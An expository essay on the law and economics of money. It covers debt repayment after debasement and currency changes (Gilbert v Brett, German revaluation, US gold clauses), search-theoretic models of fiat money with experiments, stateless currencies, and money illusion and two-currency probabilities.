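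Her proclamation withdrew the old coins and required people to accept the new ones at face value. Brett offered £100 in new coins. According to *Money, Law and Institutions* (Fox 2020), Gilbert refused them and demanded either old coins or enough new ones to contain the same amount of silver.

The judges of the Privy Council in Dublin decided for Brett and held that Gilbert had shown contempt for the royal prerogative. They reasoned that only the sovereign could decide what coins were made of and set their face value. The old coins were now only bullion, so Gilbert was asking for payment in money that no longer legally existed.

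Sources date the case to 1604 or 1605. The law report places it in the second year of James I's reign (March 1604 to March 1605), and Bagwell puts the decision in the summer of 1604.

The other two theories would have given Gilbert much more. Fox (2011), in *The Case of Mixt Monies*, cites contemporary reports that prices were 25% to 100% higher in the new coins, so revalorisation would have required £125 to £200. Sterling silver was 92.5% pure, so if old and new coins weighed the same, metallism would have required about £370.

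The Dublin courts then decided their other pending cases in the same way. Bagwell writes that Ireland had in effect repudiated most of its debts, and that this destroyed credit. In early 1605 the English government agreed that the various coins in Ireland could circulate at their true value.

In continental Europe, most jurists remained metallists until the late seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They started from the Roman law of loans, under which a borrower of wine or grain had to return the same amount of the same quality. A borrower of coins therefore had to return the same amount of silver, so the debtor bore the risk of a debasement. The sixteenth-century French jurist Charles du Moulin argued instead that the value of money was a social convention established by the sovereign's decree. On that view, the lender had handed over a sum of money and not a quantity of metal. Fox describes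 how later jurists came to agree.

### What the creditor agreed to

The lawyer F. A. Mann defended nominalism by appealing to what the parties intended. Eliyahu Hirschberg's *The Nominalistic Principle* (1971) summarises the argument. Most people who make a contract do not expect money to change in value. Those who do could add a clause to protect themselves, and a court should not invent one for them.

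During the Civil War, Congress made paper notes legal tender, so creditors had to accept them even though nobody could exchange them for gold on demand. In *Knox v. Lee* (1871), the US Supreme Court held that creditors had to accept the notes even for debts that people had taken on before the change, because everyone who contracts for a sum of money does so subject to the government's power over the currency.

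If that is correct, the fixed-rule and rule-in-force readings of a debt can agree. The rules in force when Brett made his promise allowed the sovereign to change the coinage, so applying all of them would give the same £100 in new coins as applying the later rules. Metallism requires a narrower version of the old rules, which includes the silver content of the coins but leaves out the power to alter it.

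In his dissent in *Knox v. Lee*, Justice Field argued that a contract for money is no different from a contract for goods or land, and that the government should not interfere with either. The legal scholar A. Levontin used the same comparison to defend nominalism, arguing that a creditor should get the promised number of pounds, just as a buyer who has ordered wheat gets the promised amount even if its price has fallen. The comparison can support either side, depending on whether the debtor promised a particular kind of coin or a number of units.

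Hirschberg rejects the comparison with wheat in an article that shares the book's title, because money is what people use to measure the value of wheat and other things. If the value of money changes, a creditor who receives the same number of units has received a different amount by the measure both parties were using. Hirschberg concludes in *The Nominalistic Principle* that nominalism rests on the fiction that money has a stable value. Most lawyers now state the rule without that fiction, holding only that the value of money is irrelevant to the size of a debt.

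### German mortgages after the inflation

The German inflation severely strained nominalism. When the government stabilised the currency in November 1923, one new mark was worth a trillion old ones. Under a strict nominalist rule, someone with a 10,000-mark mortgage from 1913 could have paid it off with a hundred-millionth of a new mark and kept the land.

Some judges had already let lenders refuse repayment in paper marks. In May 1923 the *Otago Daily Times* reported in *German Finance* that the High Court at Darmstadt had done so for a mortgage loan made in gold marks.

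Germany's supreme court, the Reichsgericht, took the same side on 28 November 1923. A landowner had offered paper marks in 1920 to pay off a pre-war mortgage and wanted the lender to release the land. The court relied on paragraph 242 of the Civil Code, which requires debtors to perform their obligations in good faith. The judges reasoned that the land had normally risen greatly in value in paper marks, so the debtor already had a gain to offset a larger debt, according to a translation published by the University of Texas School of Law. They thought it didn't matter whether lawyers had accepted revaluation in 1920, because a legal mistake made then could not bind a court in 1923.

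The judges called for the interests of both parties to be weighed fairly, which is less definite than a rule of equal purchasing power. Two debtors with identical loans might owe different sums if only one of them still had valuable land. The judges' standard would therefore have required a separate inquiry into every mortgage in Germany.

The government soon replaced these inquiries with fixed percentages. A decree of February 1924 set most surviving mortgages at 15% of their original gold value and treated those already repaid as settled. The Revaluation Law of 16 July 1925 raised the figure to 25% and reopened some of the repaid mortgages. The 10,000-mark mortgage was therefore worth 1,500 new marks under the decree and 2,500 under the law.

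These sums do not follow any one of the three theories. Hirschberg notes that officials measured old debts in gold marks, which no longer circulated, and calculated the gold mark's value from the dollar exchange rate. They began with this metallic measure and then reduced the result to what they thought debtors could afford. How long a creditor had held a claim could also matter. A newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past describes an invitation to apply for revaluation of industrial companies' debentures (a kind of bond), open only to people who had held theirs since before July 1920.

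### The American gold clauses

Many American lenders had protected themselves by contract, as Mann's argument implies lenders should. Their bonds promised payment in gold coin of the weight and purity in force when the bond was issued. In June 1933 Congress declared these gold clauses void. In January 1934 the government raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce, so if the clauses had been enforced, debtors would have had to pay about $1.69 for every dollar they owed.

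The Supreme Court decided the resulting cases in February 1935. In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.*, the holder of a railway bond claimed $38.10 for an interest payment of $22.50. The Court allowed only $22.50, by five votes to four. It held that the bond's gold clause promised money, not gold as a commodity, and that private contracts could not limit Congress's power over money. It also pointed to the disruption that would follow if debtors had to pay $1.69 for each dollar they owed while still receiving their own income in ordinary dollars.

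In *Perry v. United States*, the government itself was the debtor. Perry held a $10,000 bond from 1918 and claimed $16,931.25. The Court held that Congress could not cancel the gold clause in the government's own bonds, because the power to borrow would mean little if Congress could alter its promises afterwards. But it awarded Perry nothing extra, because he had not shown that he had lost any purchasing power. Consumer prices were slightly lower in 1935 than in 1918.

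All three theories therefore appear in *Perry*. The contract promised metal, Congress offered a number of dollars, and the Court measured the loss in purchasing power. Perry lost more than $6,900 worth of metal if a debt is a claim to metal, but he lost nothing if it is a claim to what the money will buy.

### The recurrent link

Nominalism needs an extra step when the currency unit changes. A rule that a debt of 100 pounds is paid with 100 pounds does not cover someone who owes leva in a country that now uses euros.

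The German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp supplied this step in *The State Theory of Money* (1905). States had moved from one metal to another and sometimes to paper, so no metal could define the unit throughout its history. Knapp instead defined a new unit by how many of them the state says will discharge a debt of one old unit. Later monetary lawyers call this the recurrent link, and it can connect a long series of currencies. A trillion German paper marks became one new mark in the 1920s, ten of the later marks became one Deutschmark for most debts in 1948, and 1.95583 Deutschmarks became one euro. By those rates alone, a debt of a trillion paper marks would now be about five cents.

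The link also distinguishes a redenomination from a debasement. A redenomination multiplies debts, balances and prices by the same factor, so neither party gains. When Elizabeth debased the Irish pound, she made one new pound count as one old pound even though it contained much less silver. Nominalists accept both rates because the state has declared what the new unit is. But a nominalist creditor, unlike an agent on the rule-in-force reading, need not think that a redenominated debt has grown.

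The European Union's Council Regulation 1103/97 states that introducing the euro does not alter the terms of a contract, excuse anyone from performing it or allow one party to end it alone, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Bulgarians' debts in lev therefore became debts in euros at the official rate, with the same interest rates and repayment dates. Without such a rule, a borrower might have argued that a promise to pay lev had become impossible to keep. Proctor (2005), in *Mann on the Legal Aspect of Money*, notes that lawyers no longer accept every part of Knapp's theory but still recognise the state's right to define its monetary unit.

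A conversion rate does not show which currency a debt is in, however. In the earlier example of a country that splits in two, both new states could declare their own crown to be worth one old crown. A debt of 100 old crowns would then have two possible successors, and if the northern crown later fell, the parties would disagree about which one they had meant. (A digital ledger that splits in two raises a similar question about ownership.)

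British judges faced this problem when the Australian pound separated from the British one. In *Adelaide Electric Supply Co. v. Prudential Assurance Co.* (1934), an English company had started paying its dividends in Australia, where the pound had fallen to about four-fifths of the value of the British one. Prudential, a shareholder, wanted British pounds. The House of Lords held that the company could pay in Australian pounds because payment was due in Australia. The judges had to look to the place of payment because both currencies had begun as the same pound. Brett's contract was similarly ambiguous because it promised payment in Dublin in money "of England".

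The state may also set several rates. In the German reform of 1948, most debts fell to a tenth of their former figure, but wages and rents kept the same figure in the new currency. What 100 old marks became therefore depended on what they were for. If a state withdraws its currency without naming a successor, courts have no rate to apply.

### The case for and against nominalism

The main argument for nominalism is certainty. Both parties can work out the debt from the contract and, if the unit has changed, one published rate. Metallism was harder to apply even when money was silver, because coins of the same denomination varied in weight and wore down with use. The judges in *Gilbert v Brett* defended a common standard on similar grounds. They argued that a country needs contracts and that contracts need money to make their terms equal.

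Revalorisation requires a measure of purchasing power, which is hard to set because people buy different things. Hirschberg points out that a devaluation may raise the price of imports while leaving many domestic prices unchanged. In the example of 100 coins, a creditor who mainly bought imports might need 180 new coins to be no worse off, while another might need 130. A court would have to investigate each creditor or use an average that was wrong for both.

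Nominalism also applies when money gains value. Hirschberg cites an American debtor who asked a court to reduce a debt for that reason and lost. Trans-Lex's *Nominal-value principle* (2020) describes nominalism as a default rule in international commerce, so parties can agree on a different measure, such as a price index.

Lenders can also allow for the risk in advance. Suppose a lender wants an expected 100 baskets and thinks there is a 25% chance of the debasement described above, after which each coin buys 1/1.6 baskets. The lender needs a promise of F coins such that

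0.75 × F + 0.25 × F/1.6 = 100,

which gives F ≈ 110. The lender may still lose if the debasement happens, but was paid to take the risk.

This defence is much weaker when the borrower controls the rule. If the government in the example borrows on these terms and then debases the coinage, it repays 110 coins that buy only 69 baskets. Lenders who expected this would ask for 160 coins. If the government promised 160 and then kept the coinage sound, it would have to repay the equivalent of 160 baskets, which gives it a further reason to debase.

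Rulers have made large profits from this power. Fox cites an estimate that the English and Irish mints made as much as £1,285,000 from debasement between 1542 and 1551. The Spanish Jesuit Juan de Mariana objected that a king who debased the coinage was taking a kind of tax, and argued in *On the Coinage* that this required the people's consent.

Hirschberg's book suggests that governments had a further reason to impose nominalism on private debts. A state that repaid its lenders in depreciated money would have trouble borrowing again, but those lenders would mind less if they could pay their own creditors in the same money. The loss then passed from creditor to creditor until it reached people who were owed money and had no debts of their own.

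Private parties could profit too. In a letter held by The National Archives, the Crown complained about merchants who bought up old debts for small sums in the new Irish coin, then used the official exchange to claim the full amount in sterling from the Crown.

The German state still favoured itself after Germany abandoned nominalism for private debts. Time's *Germany* reported that the decree that partly restored the value of private mortgages also suspended payment on the government's debts, at least until Germany had finished paying war reparations.

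## Why people want money that has no use in itself

Creditors usually collect court awards in fiat money, which has no use in itself and which nobody promises to convert into anything else. On the derived reading, people want fiat money only for the goods they can get with it, which depend on whether others will accept it. Since the late 1980s, economists have built models that start from people's wants for goods and their beliefs about other people, and have used them to work out whether anyone will want fiat money.

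### Trade between strangers

The best-known of these models come from Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright. Rupert, Schindler and colleagues, in *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (2000), set out a simple version. A very large number of people live forever and meet in pairs at random. Each can make one kind of good, never wants their own product, and cannot store goods. Making a good lowers a person's utility by c, and consuming a good they want raises it by u, which is larger than c.

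If you meet someone who makes what you want, there is a probability y that they also want what you make. You can barter only if they do, which economists call a double coincidence of wants. Money consists of notes that last forever and give no utility. A share M of the population starts with one note each. Nobody can hold more than one, and anyone holding a note cannot produce until they spend it.

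Let V₁ be the lifetime value of being a person with a note and V₀ the lifetime value of being a person without one, with future utility discounted at rate r. Let π be the probability that a seller accepts a note. If we measure time so that a person meets someone who makes what they want once per period on average, then

- rV₁ = (1 − M) × π × (u + V₀ − V₁)
- rV₀ = (1 − M) × y × (u − c) + M × π × (V₁ − V₀ − c)

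The left-hand sides are like the interest on an asset, and the right-hand sides are the income that each position brings per period. A noteholder gains only by spending the note. The person they meet has no note, and so can produce, with probability 1 − M, and agrees to sell with probability π. After the trade, the noteholder enjoys u and no longer has the note. Someone without a note can gain by bartering when there is a double coincidence of wants, or by producing for a noteholder at cost c and becoming a noteholder.

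A seller should accept a note if V₁ − V₀, the value of having one, is greater than the cost c of producing for it. Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

V₁ − V₀ − c = [(1 − M)(π − y)(u − c) − rc] / (r + π).

This is positive whenever π is above the threshold

π̂ = [rc + (1 − M)y(u − c)] / [(1 − M)(u − c)].

The threshold equals y plus rc / [(1 − M)(u − c)]. The chance that a seller accepts a note must be higher than the chance of finding a barter partner, because someone who produces for a note does the work today and benefits later.

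### Three equilibria

Suppose u = 1, c = 0.2, M = 0.5, y = 0.1 and r = 0.1. The threshold is then (0.02 + 0.04) / 0.4 = 0.15. If other sellers accept notes more than 15% of the time, a seller should always accept them. If others accept less often than that, the seller should always refuse. At exactly 15%, it makes no difference. This gives three equilibria:

| Sellers accept notes | Value with a note | Value without a note | Average |
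|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 15% of the time | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Always | 2.45 | 1.95 | 2.20 |

The notes, goods, tastes and production costs are the same in all three rows. A noteholder's life is worth 2.45 in one row and nothing in another only because other people act differently, based on what they expect of each other. The middle row is fragile, since a slight rise in acceptance would give every seller a reason to accept notes and a slight fall would give every seller a reason to refuse them.

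The value of 0 partly reflects an artificial assumption that noteholders cannot produce. If nobody accepts notes, a noteholder can neither spend the note nor produce, and so is worse off than someone without one. Rupert and colleagues also describe a version in which noteholders can produce. With the same numbers, a noteholder's life is then worth 2.87 if everyone accepts notes, compared with 2.33 for someone without one, so a note adds 0.54. If nobody accepts notes, both lives are worth 0.80 and a note adds nothing.

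Sellers may also be unsure which equilibrium they are in. Suppose a seller in the first version is offered a note and believes that everyone will accept notes from now on with probability p, and that otherwise nobody will ever accept them again. Taking the note raises the seller's lifetime value by 0.51 in the first case and lowers it by 0.40 in the second, before subtracting the 0.2 the seller gives up in either case. The note is worth taking only if p is above 0.66, or above 0.37 in the version where noteholders can produce. The 0.66 threshold is much higher than 15% because someone who faces a 15% acceptance rate can keep trying until a seller agrees, whereas waiting doesn't help if nobody will ever accept notes again.

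Expectations cannot make just anything circulate. With the other numbers unchanged, notes can circulate only if producing a good costs less than about 0.82. Kiyotaki (1992) argues in *Acceptability, Means of Payment, and Media of Exchange* that social convention matters more than an object's own qualities, but that people will refuse an object that is too costly to hold. In the first version above, people could go on accepting notes even if holding one cost up to 0.34 per period. If a note instead yielded more than 0.06 per period, as a share pays a dividend, a seller would have reason to take it even if nobody else did, so there would no longer be an equilibrium in which everyone refuses notes.

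In these versions a note buys one whole good or nothing. Rupert and colleagues also let buyers and sellers agree on how much of a good a note will buy. The model still has a steady equilibrium in which notes have value and another in which they have none, but it also has many paths on which notes buy less and less until they are worthless. This decline happens only because everyone expects it. Sellers give less for a note if they think it will buy less later.

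### What notes are a substitute for

People in the model would do better without notes if everyone produced for anyone who wanted their good. Each life would then be worth (u − c) / r = 8, compared with an average of 2.20 when everyone accepts notes and 0.80 when no notes exist and people only barter. But each person would rather receive than produce. If everyone could see what everyone else had done, the group could punish anyone who refused to produce, for instance by returning to barter. With these numbers, people are easily patient enough for that threat to work. It cannot work among strangers with no shared records, and using notes is then the next best arrangement.

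In *Interview with Neil Wallace* (Clement, 2013), Wallace, an economist who did much to develop this line of research, gives everyday examples of people managing without money. Members of an isolated Amish community help a neighbour rebuild a burnt barn without being paid, and everybody notices who turns up. Families and traditional kibbutzim can do without money for similar reasons. Economists sometimes say that money is memory, because a stranger can infer from a note that its holder has probably done something for somebody. Credit cards serve the same purpose using actual records.

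A person therefore wants notes because they want goods, and because other people accept notes and do not know that person's past.

### Wallace's dictum

In *A Dictum for Monetary Theory* (1996), Wallace turned this approach into a rule. He argued that a theory of money should describe objects by their physical properties and that the model should determine which of them people use in exchange. The theory should not contain an undefined object labelled "money". An object may be hard to divide, pay a dividend or smell bad, although Wallace added that the smell should vary with the object's weight and not with its value. He compared the rule to the view that a theory of industry should explain why firms exist instead of assuming them.

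His main targets were models in which people get utility directly from holding money. In a typical version, utility is

U = g(x) + h(m/p),

where x is the goods a person consumes, m is the number of currency units they hold and p is the price level. Economists divide by p because a function of m alone would imply that people are better off whenever the government adds a zero to everything, like the buyer of option B on the rule-in-force reading. Wallace also objected to "cash-in-advance" models, which stipulate that buyers must pay with a particular asset.

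He follows the rule in an example with two durable objects, neither of which has any use. In one equilibrium they are worth the same. In another, one is worth more than the other although nothing about the objects explains the difference, and in others at least one is worthless. Even if one object starts to pay a small dividend, the other can still be worth more in equilibrium. A model that named one of the objects "money" at the start could not have produced these results.

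### The shortcut and where it misleads

Models with money in the utility function are easier to use and can give numerical answers to questions about policy. In 2000, the economist Robert Lucas used such a model to estimate that a rise of one percentage point in interest rates due to inflation costs households about 0.012% of GDP (Babutsidze, Bonetto and colleagues, 2025, *Money, inflation tax, and trading behavior*). A model in which people hold one note or none is too crude for that kind of estimate, and Wallace conceded that his own example left no room for policy. Lucas wrote that economists also needed theories with deeper foundations, such as Kiyotaki and Wright's.

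The search model also provides a defence of assuming that people value money for itself. When everyone accepts notes, having one is worth 0.51. Suppose an economist ignores why and assumes that holding a note gives 0.051 units of utility per period. At a discount rate of 0.1, that also makes the note worth 0.51. Sellers who valued notes this way would give up 0.2 units of utility to produce goods in exchange for them, as they do in the full model. The assumption therefore gives the right answer as long as nothing else changes, although it misstates why people value notes.

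The shortcut fails when sellers change how often they accept notes. If they begin to accept notes only 10% of the time, a note is worth 0.10 and nobody should produce a good to get one. The assumed utility stays at 0.051 per period, so the shortcut predicts that sellers will keep producing for notes. Dividing by the price level doesn't help, because a note still buys one good whenever a seller takes it. The shortcut is also wrong about some policy changes. If the government issues notes to 80% of people instead of 50%, noteholders find fewer people able to produce for them, and a note is worth 0.31 instead of 0.51, even though everyone still accepts notes.

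A different problem arises when the objects that count as money change. Someone who modelled Bulgarian savers in 2025 by putting leva in their utility function would have had to decide whether to put in euros when Bulgaria adopted them in 2026. They would obviously have done so, but only because they knew why savers had wanted leva, and the function did not include that reason. Wallace makes a similar point about the Mexican peso. He argues that history does not show how pesos enter anybody's utility function, and that even a clear record of what pesos bought in the past would not show that they will buy it in future. Any defence of putting pesos in the utility function relies on a model that explains why people accept them.

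Wallace disagreed that economists should use the shortcut until something better came along. In his view, these models had produced only one important conclusion by 1996, Milton Friedman's recommendation that money should earn the same return as other assets. Every model that supported it broke the dictum. His verdict is harsh, since these models also produce estimates like Lucas's, but those estimates assume that people's demand for money will keep its present form.

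The function might literally describe a miser who likes having money for its own sake. An economist might not be able to tell the miser from an ordinary saver until sellers stopped accepting notes and the miser kept collecting them.

### Laboratory tests

Babutsidze and colleagues tested a version of Kiyotaki and Wright's 1989 model on 270 students in Osaka in 2020. In each of the 15 sessions, 18 participants played five games. Type 1 participants wanted good 1 and produced good 2, type 2 wanted good 2 and produced good 3, and type 3 wanted good 3 and produced good 1. Participants earned 130 points for consuming the good they wanted, and producing a replacement cost 30. Unlike the goods in the simpler model, these could be stored, at a cost per round of 4 points for good 1, 10 for good 2 and 20 for good 3. Participants could also hold tokens, which had no storage cost and were worth no points,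 even at the end. Each person held one good or one token at a time.

In each round a computer paired the players, and each pair could swap what they held if both agreed. After every round there was a 10% chance that the game would stop counting towards their pay. Three of the games differed only in the number of tokens, which was 2, 6 or 10 among the 18 players. In the other two games, a "government" confiscated each token with probability 8% per round, as a simple form of inflation. A player who lost a token this way then had to pay 30 points to produce a new good.

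The theory predicts that without confiscation, everyone should accept a token in exchange for any good they do not want. With confiscation, everyone should still accept except type 2 players holding good 1, because that good costs so little to store. The table shows the share of players who offered their good for a token in four of the possible situations.

| Player and good held | 6 tokens, safe | 6 tokens, confiscation | 10 tokens, safe | 10 tokens, confiscation |
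|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, good 2 | 80% | 74% | 82% | 69% |
| Type 2, good 3 | 94% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Type 2, good 1 | 60% | 35% | 44% | 23% |
| Type 3, good 1 | 73% | 54% | 83% | 50% |

Most players accepted useless tokens even though they could have traded goods without them. They were most willing when the good they held was expensive to store and, in most situations, less willing when the token might be confiscated. The number of tokens in circulation made no consistent difference. But the responses were more gradual than the theory predicts. Type 3 players should have kept accepting tokens despite the confiscations, but about half refused. Type 2 players holding good 1 took time to learn. In the game with six tokens and confiscation, the share who offered it for a token fell from 50% in the first half to 29% in the second.

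It is less clear why the players accepted the tokens. A laboratory session has to end, and a token is worthless in the last round. A perfectly rational player would refuse it then, so players in the round before should refuse it too, and so on back to the start. A random stopping rule does not remove the problem if everyone knows the session cannot go on all night. Players may have accepted tokens out of habit or a wish to cooperate, rather than because they had correctly worked out that they could spend them.

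*Is Money Essential?* (Jiang, Norman and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty with a game that has three players and only two meetings. In the first meeting, player 1 can offer player 2 a token in exchange for a good. If player 2 produces the good, player 2 loses 1 point and player 1 gains 3. Player 2 can then offer the token to player 3 on the same terms in the second meeting. In one version, players 2 and 3 do not know which of them they are, so someone offered the token has an even chance of being player 2 and able to spend it. If they expect others to accept, producing for the token is worth ½ × (3 − 1) + ½ × (−1) = 0.5 points on average, so accepting is an equilibrium. In the other version, everyone knows their position. Player 3 should refuse the token because there is nobody left to give it to, so player 2 should refuse it as well.

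Jiang and colleagues recruited 312 students at Indiana University, who each played 15 rounds, in new groups each round. When accepting tokens was an equilibrium, players produced in 52% of meetings, compared with 28% in the same game without tokens. When players had tokens but knew their positions, they produced in 35% of meetings, and the rate fell from 43% in the first five rounds to 32% in the last five. Tokens therefore made much more difference when players had reason to expect to spend them.

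The researchers told some groups that they might consider producing only when offered a token, but were free to ignore this suggestion. Where accepting tokens was an equilibrium, the suggestion raised production from 52% to 62%. Where it was not, production was 30% with the suggestion and 35% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. A non-binding suggestion could thus move people towards one equilibrium, but did not get them to act against their interest.

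Neither experiment fits the theory exactly. Even in the game with no tokens, players produced for nothing in about a quarter of meetings. In exit surveys some said they had cared about the other players' earnings, and others had made mistakes. Players who should have accepted a token when offered one did so only 60% of the time. Many of them may not have understood the game, but the rate is also close to the two-thirds that Jiang and colleagues calculate for an equilibrium with partial acceptance.

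### Currencies without a state

No government told the participants in these experiments what counted as money. Real currencies usually have a government's support, and many economists believe that notes need it to keep their value. However, two currencies have stayed in use after losing that support.

Somalia's government and central bank collapsed in 1991, but people kept using the Somali shilling even though no tax office or court backed it any longer. Luther and White's *Positively Valued Fiat Money after the Sovereign Disappears* attributes this to inertia. Somalis had accepted shillings for years, so each expected the others to continue. Past acceptance does not appear in either of the search model's value equations, but it can explain which equilibrium people expect. Introducing a new note without a state may be much harder, since the first seller to accept one has no history to rely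 on.

With nobody to stop them, businessmen, warlords and breakaway regions had new shillings printed abroad. Somalis accepted these too. According to Moneyness (2017), old official 1,000-shilling notes and newer counterfeits were each worth about 4 US cents. By then up to 98% of the notes in circulation were fake, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted in *Money without a Government*. The extra printing did lower the notes' value. *The Monetary Mechanism of Stateless Somalia* reports that the largest note fell from 30 US cents in 1991 to 3 cents in 2008, and that its purchasing power eventually settled near the cost of printing another.

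In northern Iraq, the government still existed but had disowned the older banknotes, known as Swiss dinars. The Central Bank of Iraq had replaced them elsewhere in the country with "Saddam dinars". Moneyness (2013) describes what followed, drawing on *The Institutions of Monetary Policy* (King 2004), a lecture by the Governor of the Bank of England. People in the north went on using the Swiss dinar, and the Kurdish authorities did not print any more. The government in Baghdad printed Saddam dinars to pay its bills, and by 1994 inflation had reached 500% a year. A Swiss dinar was worth two or three Saddam dinars in 1993 and 300 in 2003. It also gained value against the US dollar.

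The disowned currency therefore did far better than the official one. Current acceptance may not fully explain the Swiss dinar's value, because some holders may have hoped that a future government would redeem the notes. Hope of redemption is a weaker explanation for Somalia, where people accepted notes that no Somali government had ever issued.

Under the old Somali law, only the central bank's notes counted as money, so a trader with a drawer full of counterfeit shillings had none. A fixed-rule reading that follows that law treats the notes as worthless, while the derived reading treats them as worth wanting because they bought food. On the rule-in-force reading, the answer depends on whether the rules in force are the unrepealed law of a collapsed government or the practice of the market. Somalia's restored central bank faced a practical form of this question when it planned to issue new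 1,000-shilling notes in 2017 with help from the International Monetary Fund. It still had to decide what exchange rate, if any, to offer for the counterfeits.

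## Measuring value and belief in a currency

People accept notes because they expect others to accept them, so the value of a note can change with those expectations. Economists and decision theorists nevertheless measure how much someone values a thing by how much money they would pay for it, and how strongly someone believes something by the odds at which they would bet money on it. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that a person's willingness to bet on an event reveals the probability they give it. Both measurements depend on what a unit of the currency is worth to the person, which may depend on whether the event they are betting on happens.

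### Multiplying every price

Without uncertainty, the choice of unit should make no difference. A buyer with income m who faces prices p₁ and p₂ for two goods can afford any quantities x₁ and x₂ for which

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ ≤ m.

If a reform multiplies the income and both prices by the same factor k, both sides of the inequality grow by k, and the buyer can afford exactly what they could before. A buyer who cares only about goods should therefore choose the same quantities:

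x(kp₁, kp₂, km) = x(p₁, p₂, m).

Economists call this property homogeneity of degree zero. It applies only if the reform also multiplies savings, debts and taxes. If wages and prices rose tenfold while savings stayed the same, savers would be poorer and have good reason to buy less.

People often depart from this standard. Eldar Shafir, Peter Diamond and Amos Tversky studied how in *Money illusion* (1997). Money illusion is a tendency to think in nominal terms (the number of currency units) instead of real terms (what the units will buy). The researchers asked people to imagine that Adam, Ben and Carl each inherit the same sum, spend it at once on a house and sell the house a year later.

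| Seller | Change in all prices | Change in the value of the house | Change in what the money will buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | −25% | −23% | +2.7% |
| Ben | 0 | −1% | −1% |
| Carl | +25% | +23% | −1.6% |

Adam made the best deal, since his money buys more than it did a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents ranked him first, while 48% chose Carl, and 53% ranked Adam last. Mees and Franses (2011), in *Are Chinese Individuals prone to Money Illusion?*, report these figures alongside their own Beijing survey, which asked 415 people the question with Chinese names and prices. Of these, 64% ranked the seller in Adam's position first, and 70% ranked the one in Carl's position last. Neither sample represents its country, since the Americans were passengers at Newark airport, shoppers in New Jersey and students at Princeton, and the Chinese respondents were mostly economics students at two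 leading universities.

Some respondents may have judged each sale by its nominal profit or loss, a rule of thumb that usually works. If Adam had bought his house with a loan, the sale would have left him 23% short of what he owed, while Carl could have repaid his loan and kept a profit. In the question, the men used an inheritance and had no loan to repay, but many real buyers have mortgages, which are nominal debts.

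Another question from the 1997 survey separates people's understanding of inflation from their ideas about what makes someone happy. One woman gets a 2% raise in a year without inflation, and another gets a 5% raise in a year with 4% inflation, a real raise of about 1%. Asked who was doing better in economic terms, 71% of the Americans correctly chose the first woman. A separate group was asked who was happier, and 64% chose the second. In Beijing the figures were 82% and 61%. Most people could evidently compare the raises in real terms when asked to, which fits Shafir, Diamond and Tversky's proposal that people think in real and nominal terms at once and lean towards the nominal. The answers about happiness are weaker evidence that anyone wants a larger figure for its own sake, because respondents were guessing how somebody else would feel.

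The survey results have been replicated. FORRT's *Money Illusion*, an entry in an online record of such studies, lists a replication by Ziano and colleagues (2021) as successful. They measured the effect in the salary question with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1, and got 0.28, compared with 0.26 in the original study.

Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran looked for the same tendency in people's behavior. In their 2001 experiment, students in Switzerland set prices in a game. Some saw their payoffs in nominal units, and others saw the same payoffs in real terms. When a monetary shock required all prices to change, those who saw nominal payoffs adjusted much more slowly. Mees and Franses report that the delay was substantial after a negative shock, when prices had to fall, and rather small after a positive one.

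Luba Petersen and Abel Winn challenged this interpretation in 2014, and Fehr and Tyran published a reply defending it. The interpretation is open to dispute because slow adjustment can have several causes. One player may mistake a large nominal payoff for a large real one. Another may know the difference but find the conversion difficult. A third may understand the payoffs fully but keep their price high because they expect the others to adjust slowly. Only the first player is confused about what the units are worth, and none of them has to want nominal units for their own sake.

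The tendency may also affect large purchases. Mees and Franses describe research by Markus Brunnermeier and Christian Julliard (2008) on house buyers who mistake a fall in inflation for a fall in the real interest rate. These buyers underestimate the real cost of their future mortgage payments and bid too much. Brunnermeier and Julliard found that inflation and nominal interest rates explained a large share of the mispricing of British houses between 1966 and 2004.

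### One agent with two sets of probabilities

When a currency's future value is uncertain, measuring value in a different currency can change what an agent appears to believe, even if the agent makes no mistakes. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with an example about dollars and yen.

An agent is unsure whether a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow. The agent is indifferent between three bets, each of which pays one dollar in a different one of these states and nothing in the other two. If a dollar has the same utility in every state, each state must have probability 1/3.

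Now suppose that the bets pay in yen. Within each state, the agent is indifferent between a dollar and the yen it will buy. Receiving 100 yen in the first state is therefore as good a prospect as receiving 125 yen in the second or 150 yen in the third. If a yen has the same utility in every state, the probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ must satisfy

100q₁ = 125q₂ = 150q₃.

Since they add up to 1, they are 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37.

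| Yen to the dollar | Probability implied by dollar bets | Probability implied by yen bets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 15/37 ≈ 0.405 |
| 125 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 12/37 ≈ 0.324 |
| 150 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 10/37 ≈ 0.270 |

A bookmaker could not profit from the difference by betting with the agent in both currencies, because both columns describe the same preferences. We can check this by finding how many yen the agent would agree today to take for a dollar, with both payable tomorrow in every state.

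- In dollars, y yen will be worth y/100, y/125 or y/150. With probabilities of 1/3, the average is 37y/4500, which equals one dollar when y = 4500/37 ≈ 121.62.
- In yen, a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150. With the yen probabilities, the average is (15 × 100 + 12 × 125 + 10 × 150)/37 = 4500/37 ≈ 121.62.

The agent has one personal exchange rate, 121.62, whichever currency we calculate it in. A contradiction appears only if someone combines the dollar probabilities with yen values. That gives an average of 125 yen, but an agent who paid 125 yen for a dollar would give up yen they value at about $1.03.

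*The Theory of Two-Currency Gambles* distinguishes gambles that pay immediately from those that pay later. An agent can evaluate an immediate gamble consistently in either currency. If payment comes later, the exchange rate is also a risk, and under some conditions the agent's utility function should include that rate.

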